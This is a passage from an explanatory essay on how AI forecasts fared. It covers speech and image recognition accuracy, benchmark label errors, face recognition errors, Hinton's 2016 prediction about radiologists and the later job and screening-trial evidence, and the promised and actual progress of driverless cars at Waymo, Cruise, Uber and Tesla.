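Background noise as loud as the voice raised the same Qwen model's error rate only from 4.7% to 7.4%, but when Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the audio, the rate rose to 34%. Overlapping speech also remains difficult. The parity tests mostly avoided it by giving the machine one side of the call at a time, and specialists surveyed in 2015 still listed it among the obstacles to automatic television captions.

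### How good speech had to be

Speech recognition came into mass use before it was perfect. Google made automatic captions available across YouTube in March 2010, and Apple released its voice assistant Siri in October 2011. In June 2012 an investment bank tested Siri on 1,600 common searches, and it resolved 68% of them correctly in a quiet place and 62% on a loud street. People kept using it, presumably because a failed request wastes a few seconds and they notice the failure at once.

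Price also mattered. In the comparison by Faria and colleagues, Microsoft's cloud service made 4.5% errors on Switchboard for 3.3 cents a minute, while the human service Rev made 4.8% for $1.25, nearly 40 times as much. Few customers would pay the difference for a searchable record of a meeting, but they might for a court record. The specialists expected automatic transcripts of public proceedings only in 2030, because such transcripts have to be highly reliable. Respondents quoted in the earlier, 2016 edition of *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* pointed out that even when error rates are low, people may prefer another way of doing the same job, as they did when they booked flights on websites rather than by talking to a machine.

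### Images: from one summer to ImageNet

A famous missed date in computer vision comes from *The Summer Vision Project*, a memo that Seymour Papert of MIT wrote in July 1966. It set the summer workers to separate balls, bricks and cylinders from a plain background in July, and to move on in August to busier surfaces, such as a cigarette pack, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was a program that would name objects by matching them against a list of known ones. This was more modest than the plan to solve vision in one summer that people often describe, but Papert still badly underestimated the job. Programs that could name everyday objects in ordinary photographs came more than 45 years later.

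The annual ImageNet competition measured progress in image recognition. Programs had five guesses to identify which of 1,000 categories a photograph from the web belonged to. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton got 15.3% of the photographs wrong, while the next best entry got 26.2% wrong. By 2015 the winning entry, from Microsoft, got 3.6% wrong.

News reports called this superhuman, since the human error rate was supposed to be 5.1%. That number came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a student at Stanford, who practiced on 500 pictures and then labeled 1,500. A second volunteer who had practiced less got 12% wrong. The categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the human score depends largely on how long a person is willing to study them. As with the telephone calls, the machine beat a human error rate that more effort would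 have lowered.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for image classifiers by following the original ImageNet procedure as exactly as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which they equated with about five years of progress. The new pictures were probably slightly harder, and small changes in difficulty seem to matter more than researchers had assumed. It is less likely that researchers had tuned their programs to the old test, because the ranking of the programs hardly changed and the better ones lost less accuracy.

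Andrei Barbu and colleagues made a harder test, ObjectNet, in the same year. They paid people to photograph household objects at home in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its side, and against randomly chosen backgrounds. Classifiers' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points because they had learned from pictures of chairs standing upright in dining rooms.

That gap mostly closed within three years, which showed that the trouble classifiers had with odd angles in 2019 was not permanent. In 2022 Google's CoCa, which had learned from a much larger collection of captioned pictures, scored 86.3% on ImageNet and 82.7% on ObjectNet without special training for either.

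Recognition products were also released before they were reliable. In May 2015, Google Photos began letting people search their own pictures by content. Within weeks it had labeled two Black people as gorillas, and Google responded by blocking the label. An average error rate low enough for finding pictures of the beach did not rule out unacceptable mistakes like this one.

### Faces: two kinds of error

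A face recognition system can fail to match two photographs of the same person, or it can match photographs of two different people. Making the system stricter reduces the second error but increases the first, so no single number describes its accuracy. False matches also increase with the size of the database. A system that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million is excellent for unlocking a phone, but searching for a face among 12 million strangers at the same setting would produce about 12 false matches.

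In NIST's 2018 evaluation of face recognition, the best systems failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches through good portraits of some 12 million people, down from 4% in 2014. NIST attributed most of the remaining failures to aging and injury. It also found that for at least 10% of the pictures, those of poor quality or taken many years apart, the systems often found the right person but with such low confidence that someone had to check the match.

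Face recognition programs make far more errors on photographs taken without the subject's cooperation. In 2020, William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, using NIST data, cited a leading program whose error rate rose from 0.1% on mugshots to 9.3% on pictures of people "in the wild."

Face recognition programs also make more errors on some groups than others. Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST (2019) examined 189 programs and found that many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The most accurate programs had much smaller differences. Several programs developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training pictures cause much of the gap.

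How accurate recognition needs to be depends on what happens after a mistake. When Apple introduced face unlocking in 2017, it put the chance that a random stranger could open the phone at one in a million. If the phone fails to recognize its owner, the owner types a passcode. In January 2020, Detroit police relied on a false facial recognition match from a blurry security video and arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he had not committed.

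### Why "perfect" may have no date

If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, a flawless system scores 95%, because it disagrees with the answer key on exactly those 5%. A system that is actually right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the key's, scores about 0.97 × 0.95, or 92%. To score above 95%, a system would have to repeat some of the key's mistakes, which it may well learn to do if the same people labeled the training pictures in the same way.

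In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known tests and asked people to check them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures usually used to report results. People checked only the flagged labels, so the true shares are probably higher.

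On that estimate, a flawless system allowed one guess per picture would score around 94% on ImageNet. CoCa, after further training on ImageNet itself, had reached 91% by 2022. Perhaps six of the nine points it lacked were due to the labels. The 94% is approximate because some of the disputed pictures show several objects, and a system that correctly names one of them may be marked wrong if the label names another.

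Better labels would raise the highest accuracy a system could score, as they did for Switchboard, but some disagreements have no right answer. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which even extremely careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words. The linguist who corrected Switchboard could not always tell whether a speaker had said "I'm" or "I am," and had instructions to write the contraction when it was truly ambiguous. A system that writes "I am" in such a case breaks that convention but has not misheard the speaker. Identical twins set a similar limit for face recognition. The programs in NIST's 2018 evaluation could not reliably tell twins apart, and even relatives sometimes mix them up in photographs.

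## The prediction that AI would replace radiologists

Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, so progress in image recognition seemed to threaten their jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind the neural network that won ImageNet in 2012, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years "deep learning" (the training of neural networks with many layers) "is going to do better than radiologists." He then added, as quoted in The New Republic, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

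The five-year deadline for Hinton's prediction passed in 2021 and the ten-year deadline in late 2026. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed judging the prediction in November 2026, which has now passed.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. He now separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, from the advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside Hinton's expertise. That advice makes sense only if hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists. So Hinton made one forecast about software, with a date but no criteria for judging whether it came true, and implied another about employment.

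### Reading scans

Software beat radiologists on some tests almost immediately. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), the researcher Deena Mousa described CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that do the same for hundreds of diseases.

Radiologists had reason to distrust such results. In trials in the 1990s, they read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) more accurately when a program marked suspicious spots. Researchers then studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 ordinary American clinics. The seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa also describes, specialists who saw the program's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a second group caught 68% on the same films without prompts. Many doctors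 seem to have assumed that a film without prompts was clean.

Newer software has done much better in ordinary use. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and highlighted suspicious areas for them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the interim results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, added two years of follow-up.

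| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group, or about 80%. Radiologists in that group did 44% fewer readings, and the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups.

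Cancers found between screenings either were missed by the test or grew quickly, and they tend to be more dangerous. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. The AI group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been caught at a later screening or never have made the woman ill, so the gain in health is probably smaller than the gain in detection.

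The trial doesn't quite test Hinton's claim, because at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. A study led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm comes closer. In that study, AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists in breast screening, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

Evidence for most other scans is limited. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 devices had a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and only three of those had one that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Hinton was roughly right about screening mammograms, and right about many single diseases if the AI's performance in tests is enough evidence. Very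 few hospital trials have tested whether he was right about the rest.

### Jobs, pay and training places

The employment forecast was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. The number enrolled to treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance for older people, rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

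Employers would hire more radiologists if they could. A recruiting site counted 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*, though that figure is based on about 177 radiologists. A much larger survey of physicians, summarized in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, put the rise at 6.6%. Mousa reports that pay rose 48% between 2015 and 2025. American prices rose by about a third over those years, so radiologists' buying power grew far less than their pay.

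Training programs did the opposite of what Hinton advised. They offered a record 1,478 places in 2026, 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). Student interest has fallen slightly. The main diagnostic programs left one of 1,129 places empty in 2022 and 25 of 1,239 in 2026 (AuntMinnie, 2026). The program directors' association, APDR, reports that the number of applicants has fallen 15.5% since 2023. Fear of AI may be one cause, but we can't tell from these figures.

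News reports tend to exaggerate when they call this a boom. The number of radiologists per 100,000 people barely rose between 2010 and 2022, from 11.1 to 11.5, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Americans got older and more of them had insurance, so doctors ordered more scans, while the number of radiologists grew slowly. One would expect high pay and unfilled posts as a result, with or without AI, but they do show that the advice to stop training radiologists would have done harm. There were 5,630 radiologists in training in 2024, according to the same report, and there would have been almost none if programs had stopped admitting people in 2016.

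### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Hospitals have had many AI products for radiology to choose from, but use has been uneven. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 76% of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists use AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those who had tried or adopted AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

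Most of these products answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest CT shows a broken rib. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work, and would still have to decide which to run. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes some newer systems that draft a preliminary interpretation, but somebody still has to know enough to notice when the draft is wrong.

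Accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used on scans from a hospital it wasn't trained on, because the equipment and record-keeping differ. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at a single hospital. Developers tend to train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which doctors already find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

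The law treats software that assists a doctor very differently from software that works alone. To sell an assistant, a company has to show the FDA that it matches a product already on the market. Software that works alone must also reliably reject any scan it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products that do this, and it accepts only adults who have two sharp pictures and no earlier diagnosis. The FDA shows little sign of relaxing its rules. In April 2026 it refused to exempt some radiology software from review before sale, citing uneven performance and the risk of false results (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*).

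Even after software is approved, a hospital needs someone to pay if it misses a tumor. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and a faulty program could harm many patients before anyone noticed. Many insurers therefore cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR got around this by agreeing to pay for the software's mistakes.

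Payment rules also discourage hospitals from replacing radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid (the latter is public insurance for people on low incomes) pay for a reading only if a physician does the final one, so a hospital that dropped its radiologists would save their salaries but lose this income. Payment rules once encouraged the use of software, though. In 2001, Medicare began paying radiologists an extra $7 per screening for using the early mammogram programs, and by 2010 they used them on about 74% of mammograms despite the disappointing results. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

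Reading scans is also only part of the job. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and similar work. A reader fairly objected in a comment under Mousa's article that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. For them, the share must be much higher. Gans and his co-authors examined these duties for their book *Prediction Machines* and concluded that people would still be needed to choose the images, use them during procedures and overrule the software. They left open whether those people would be radiologists.

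Reading scans faster can lead doctors to order more of them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors who once waited three days for a report could have it in a day and a half, so they ordered scans they would previously have skipped. Scanners also improved in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from faster reading.

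### Early or wrong

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together, with AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy," according to The Decoder.

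The narrower meaning fits what he said about deep learning, but his comparison of radiologists to a coyote that has run off a cliff and his advice to stop training them were about careers. He gave no new date for software that needs no radiologist, so a slip ratio can't be calculated.

Some hospital executives think AI can already do what the prediction said it would. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulations allowed. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that the software isn't ready for this on any meaningful scale and that patients would bear the risk. There have been too few trials for Katz to know that he is right about most kinds of scan.

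David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of New York City, makes a more limited claim. He says AI is right 99.97% of the time in low-risk patients with an essentially negative scan, according to *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a post by Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists. That number is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called every scan normal would be right on every normal scan. The figure doesn't measure how many abnormal scans the software calls normal, which is what matters for replacing radiologists.

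The argument that AI arrived early in radiology is stronger in Sweden, where many regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. There the software takes over work that a second radiologist used to do. American clinics would save much less work by copying the method, because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, and the AI group in the Swedish trial still averaged about 1.15 readings per woman.

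Hinton could still prove right about jobs over a longer period. Suppose software halves the time spent reading scans, which takes up 36% of a radiologist's day. Each scan would then need 82% of the work it needs now, so a 22% increase in scans would keep the same number of radiologists fully busy. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports projections that American scans will increase by 17% to 27% by 2055 and the supply of radiologists by nearly 26%. Total work would then hardly grow while the workforce grew by about a quarter, which could turn the shortage into a surplus unless faster reading again led doctors to order many more scans.

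## Driverless cars: the industry's dates, Waymo's service and Tesla's promise

Carmakers have long sold software that helps drivers who keep watching the road. From 2012 on, the industry's leaders promised cars that would drive without anyone watching the road, which is harder to achieve, and most of them named a year when these cars would arrive.

### Levels of automation and two ways to remove the driver

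The engineering society SAE International sorts driving systems into levels 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed while a person watches the road. At level 3 the person may look away in certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within its operating area, meaning the places, roads and conditions its maker allows. A level 5 car needs no driver anywhere.

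The levels of driving automation depend on who is responsible, not on how well the car drives. A car could cross a city a hundred times without a mistake and still be at level 2 if its maker requires a person to watch it.

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, aimed for level 4. It maps each area in detail and fits its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. The Jaguars it has used for most of its service carry 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars. Waymo can remove the driver in one district, check how the cars perform, and then add another district. But the equipment is expensive, and each new city takes months of preparation.

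Tesla relies on cameras and on neural networks trained with video from its customers' cars. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2019 that anyone relying on lidar was "doomed." Tesla's plan is attractive because one software update could turn millions of cars already on the road into driverless ones. However, a car sold to work on any road has to be reliable on all of them before its owner can stop watching. Tesla therefore could not reach a small version of its original milestone early by starting in an easy suburb, as Waymo could.

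### The industry's dates

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, told a TED audience in March 2015 that his elder son was 11 and could get a driver's license in four and a half years. He said his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. Ford, the ride-hailing company Lyft, General Motors (GM) and Waymo soon announced plans too.

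| Forecast or plan | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can use driverless cars | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Urmson, 2015: his son won't need a license | Late 2019 | No driverless service was open to the general public |
| Ford, 2016: mass-produced cars without steering wheels for ride-hailing | 2021 | Ford's partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
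| Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides in driverless cars | 2021 | Not reached |
| Lyft, 2016: private cars all but gone from major US cities | 2025 | Not reached |
| GM, 2017: driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Small public service from 2022, closed in 2023 |
| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 1,500 cars in May 2025 |
| Waymo, May 2018: up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | No year given | Several hundred, which Waymo retired in 2023 |

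Some of these were less firm than people remember. "Up to 62,000" was the most that Waymo might buy, not the number it expected to run, and Urmson was stating a goal. Urmson also made a much better forecast at a conference in March 2016. He said the wait might be three years or thirty, and that the truth was a bit of both, because the cars would probably come first to places with good weather and easy roads. Phoenix has both, while Denver gets a lot of snow, and Waymo opened to public riders there only in September 2026.

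The companies' leaders noticed the problem fairly soon. Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, said in April 2019 that the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles."

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, has kept a chart of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts none of them as fulfilled, even late. His count depends partly on a strict definition of "driverless" that excludes Waymo.

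### Uber and Cruise

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

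Two safeguards also failed. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and had built a one-second delay into its own braking system to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. The employee in the driver's seat, who was meant to catch the software's mistakes, was streaming a television show on a phone. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs correcting, which is a problem for any level 2 system. Uber stopped testing for nine months, and in December 2020 it sold the division to Aurora, which Urmson had co-founded.

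Cruise, which GM owned, got much further. In August 2023 California let it charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. State officials said that the company had not shown them the part of the video with the dragging at their first meeting. GM halted the service nationwide, and in December 2024 it gave up on driverless taxis after spending more than $10 billion. Cruise had already missed its 2019 date because its cars weren't ready. The software's mistake in the crash was serious, but the company might have survived it if its handling of the crash hadn't lost it the regulators'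 trust.

### Waymo's service in 2026

Waymo started with about 50 square miles of Phoenix's suburbs. At the end of 2025 it operated in five metropolitan areas and had promised five more for 2026. By September 2 it had exceeded that promise and offered public rides in 14 US cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

The best figures on use come from California, where companies must file reports with the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates from these reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, which was 50% more than a year before. Weekly rides were only about 8% above their April peak. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and rides fell over the summer.

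Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September, and 47.9% of those miles were without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were driving around new territory before it opened, but the data don't show which explanation is right. If demand is the reason, Waymo can already provide more rides than customers want. In 2018 it planned for a million trips a day, and its service now operates at a small fraction of that size.

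### Is it safer than a human driver?

Two studies give the main evidence. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, compared 56.7 million miles of driving by Waymo's driverless cars with human driving in the same areas and on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though that estimate is based on only a few crashes.

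Most of the researchers worked for Waymo. Comparing its cars with human drivers is difficult because Waymo has to report even minor contact, while people often drive away from small collisions without telling the police. The researchers corrected for this by estimating how many human crashes go unreported, so their results depend somewhat on that estimate.

Insurance claims avoid much of this problem. In 2024 Di Lillo and colleagues, a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, published *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* They counted liability claims, which people bring when they hold the other driver responsible. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Based on 500,000 claims to Swiss Re, human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo had 88% fewer damage claims and 92%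 fewer injury claims. New cars have better brakes and warning systems than old ones, so the team also compared Waymo with recent human-driven models, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

The evidence that Waymo causes fewer injuries is therefore strong, although the company helped produce nearly all of it. Neither study establishes whether Waymo also causes fewer deaths, because deaths are so rare that a comparison needs hundreds of millions of miles.

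California's data are at least consistent with the studies. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state from July to September 2026, including trivial ones, down from 291 in the previous quarter. The rate, 6.0 per million miles, was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data.

Waymo's recalls show which mistakes remained. A recall of this kind is usually a software update that the company sends to every car.

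| Recall | Cars | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, as another vehicle towed it at an odd angle |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car drove into a telephone pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed school buses that had stopped for children |

All of Waymo's cars run the same software, so they can fail in the same way on the same afternoon, as the two that hit one truck did. Human drivers pose less of this risk, because one person's misjudgment rarely causes the next driver to repeat it. A software fix also reaches all the cars at once, but it may not work the first time. In Austin, the school district continued to record Waymo cars illegally passing its buses after the company's first attempt to correct the problem.

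### Brooks's predictions and the people who help remotely

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a table of dated predictions about driverless cars and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. He expected a driverless taxi service in a major US city no earlier than 2021, and only with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. He expected such a service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028, and one that could pick up and drop off passengers anywhere within some area no earlier than 2032.

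Many readers thought Brooks's predictions were very pessimistic in 2018, but he now says they were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He is right that they held up far better than the executives' promises. But a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens early, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens.

Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025 and wrote that the service "looks and feels like" the one he had expected no earlier than 2032. That would make his forecast eight years too late. He doesn't count it as a miss on his scorecard, because Waymo's cars can request remote help from people, and he doesn't consider such cars driverless.

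He gives three reasons for this. First, when the executives made their forecasts, a self-driving car meant one that needed no human control, either on board or from a distance. Second, driverless taxis were meant to save the cost of a driver, and every person employed in a control room or on the street reduces that saving. Besides its remote staff, Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

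Waymo's staff can be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested confirmation from staff. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. Stationary Waymos blocked busy intersections until the company suspended its service in the area.

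The definition in the first part is open to dispute. SAE's own standard distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person gives advice and the car continues to drive itself. The standard allows remote assistance at level 4. When remote staff advise a Waymo on whether to cross an intersection, nobody is steering the car or watching the road in case it makes a mistake.

California's figures also weaken the argument about money. Brooks reports a belief that remote help happens every few miles. According to Hubbard, Waymo logged 161,824 stops at which its remote team helped a car from July to September 2026. That is one for every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. The count may leave out questions that staff answered while the car kept moving, so the two figures might not measure quite the same thing.

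Remote advice may take little labor. The total comes to about 1,760 stops a day, and if we assume that each took five minutes of somebody's time, the work would fill 18 eight-hour shifts. Waymo gave about 44,000 rides a day in the state that quarter, which would have taken human drivers some 2,200 shifts at 20 rides each. This suggests that remote advice wouldn't keep the service from making money, but it doesn't prove that the service is profitable, because Waymo also pays for standby staff, cleaning and charging.

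So Brooks has identified a real milestone that nobody has reached, a taxi service that never needs outside help. But "driverless" can reasonably mean other things, and missing this milestone seems a poor reason to deny that Waymo has achieved unsupervised driving. If Waymo counts, one of the best-known skeptics was too pessimistic, while the executives were too optimistic.

His prediction about 50 cities looks safer, because Waymo would have to expand from 14 cities to 50 by the end of 2027 to prove it wrong.

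### Tesla's dates

Tesla has sold a package called "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) since October 2016, at one point for $15,000. The software is level 2, so the driver must watch it. Musk has predicted many times when that would change.

| Date | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About December 2017 | Not reached |
| January 2016 | A car in New York can drive itself to its owner in Los Angeles | About January 2018 | Not reached |
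| October 2016 | Tesla will demonstrate a drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls | End of 2017 | Tesla never gave the demonstration |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road | 2020 | None in 2020 |
| January 2022 | FSD safer than a human driver | 2022 | Supervision still required |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD for owners in Texas and California | 2025 | Not reached |
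| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with nobody in the car | June 2025 | Started in June with a Tesla employee in the front seat |
| April 2025 | Owners can sleep in their cars in many US cities | End of 2025 | Not reached |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars | Fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest | Postponed in October |
| October 2026 | The first customers' cars join Tesla's robotaxi fleet | Second quarter of 2027 | Still open |

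Musk renewed the promise of a coast-to-coast drive in February 2018, saying it would take three months, or six at most. Around the end of 2025, a Tesla owner named David Moss reported driving from Los Angeles to South Carolina on FSD without taking over. That is close to what Tesla had promised for 2017, but Moss sat behind the wheel and was responsible for the car the whole way. One successful trip with a person ready to step in is also much weaker evidence than it would have seemed in 2016. Waymo's cars drive more than a hundred times that distance in California every day.

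In his often-quoted prediction of a million robotaxis "next year for sure," Musk was counting ordinary customers' cars, which a software update would make driverless, and he warned that regulators might not approve them everywhere. Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, so he was roughly right about the number of cars. But the software didn't exist, and Tesla has since conceded that the computer in those cars could never have run it.

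That computer, Hardware 3, came out in 2019, and Tesla told buyers it was enough for full self-driving. In April 2026 Musk admitted that the roughly four million cars with Hardware 3 cannot drive unsupervised, according to PCWPlus' *Musk önvezető álma még mindig nagyon messze van*. That month the company talked about retrofitting them. Lambert's (2026) *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* notes that in October the company skipped the shareholders' fifth-ranked question, which was about free upgrades, but answered some that ranked lower.

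At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk blamed a flaw in the memory controller. Schock (2026) reports in *Tesla HW3* that the flaw leaves Hardware 3 with an eighth of the memory bandwidth of Tesla's current computer, when it should have had a third. Tesla has in effect dropped the retrofit and no longer intends to keep its promise to these customers, who can now expect a discount or a transfer of their software to another car.

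Musk's predictions for 2025 were wrong about the taxi service too. In October he said that Tesla would have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was talking about doubling a fleet of about 30, according to Brooks. In January 2026 Musk said that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of data, and in April he moved the date when owners would get it to the end of 2026, according to Amoussou (2026) in *Tesla : promise pour fin 2025, la conduite autonome d'Elon Musk attendra 2027*.

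The October 2026 target is much narrower than "complete autonomy." Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the company could let the first customers' cars join its robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, explains that an owner's car would then drive unsupervised only where Tesla's taxis already operate. Most of those zones cover small parts of a city, and the cars largely avoid freeways. One rider in Austin reported a 70-minute trip that would have taken ten minutes by highway, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*.

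Tesla's original advantage over Waymo was that it wouldn't need to remove the driver one limited area at a time. It now does this too, though it still uses cameras where Waymo uses lidar.

### How far the date has moved

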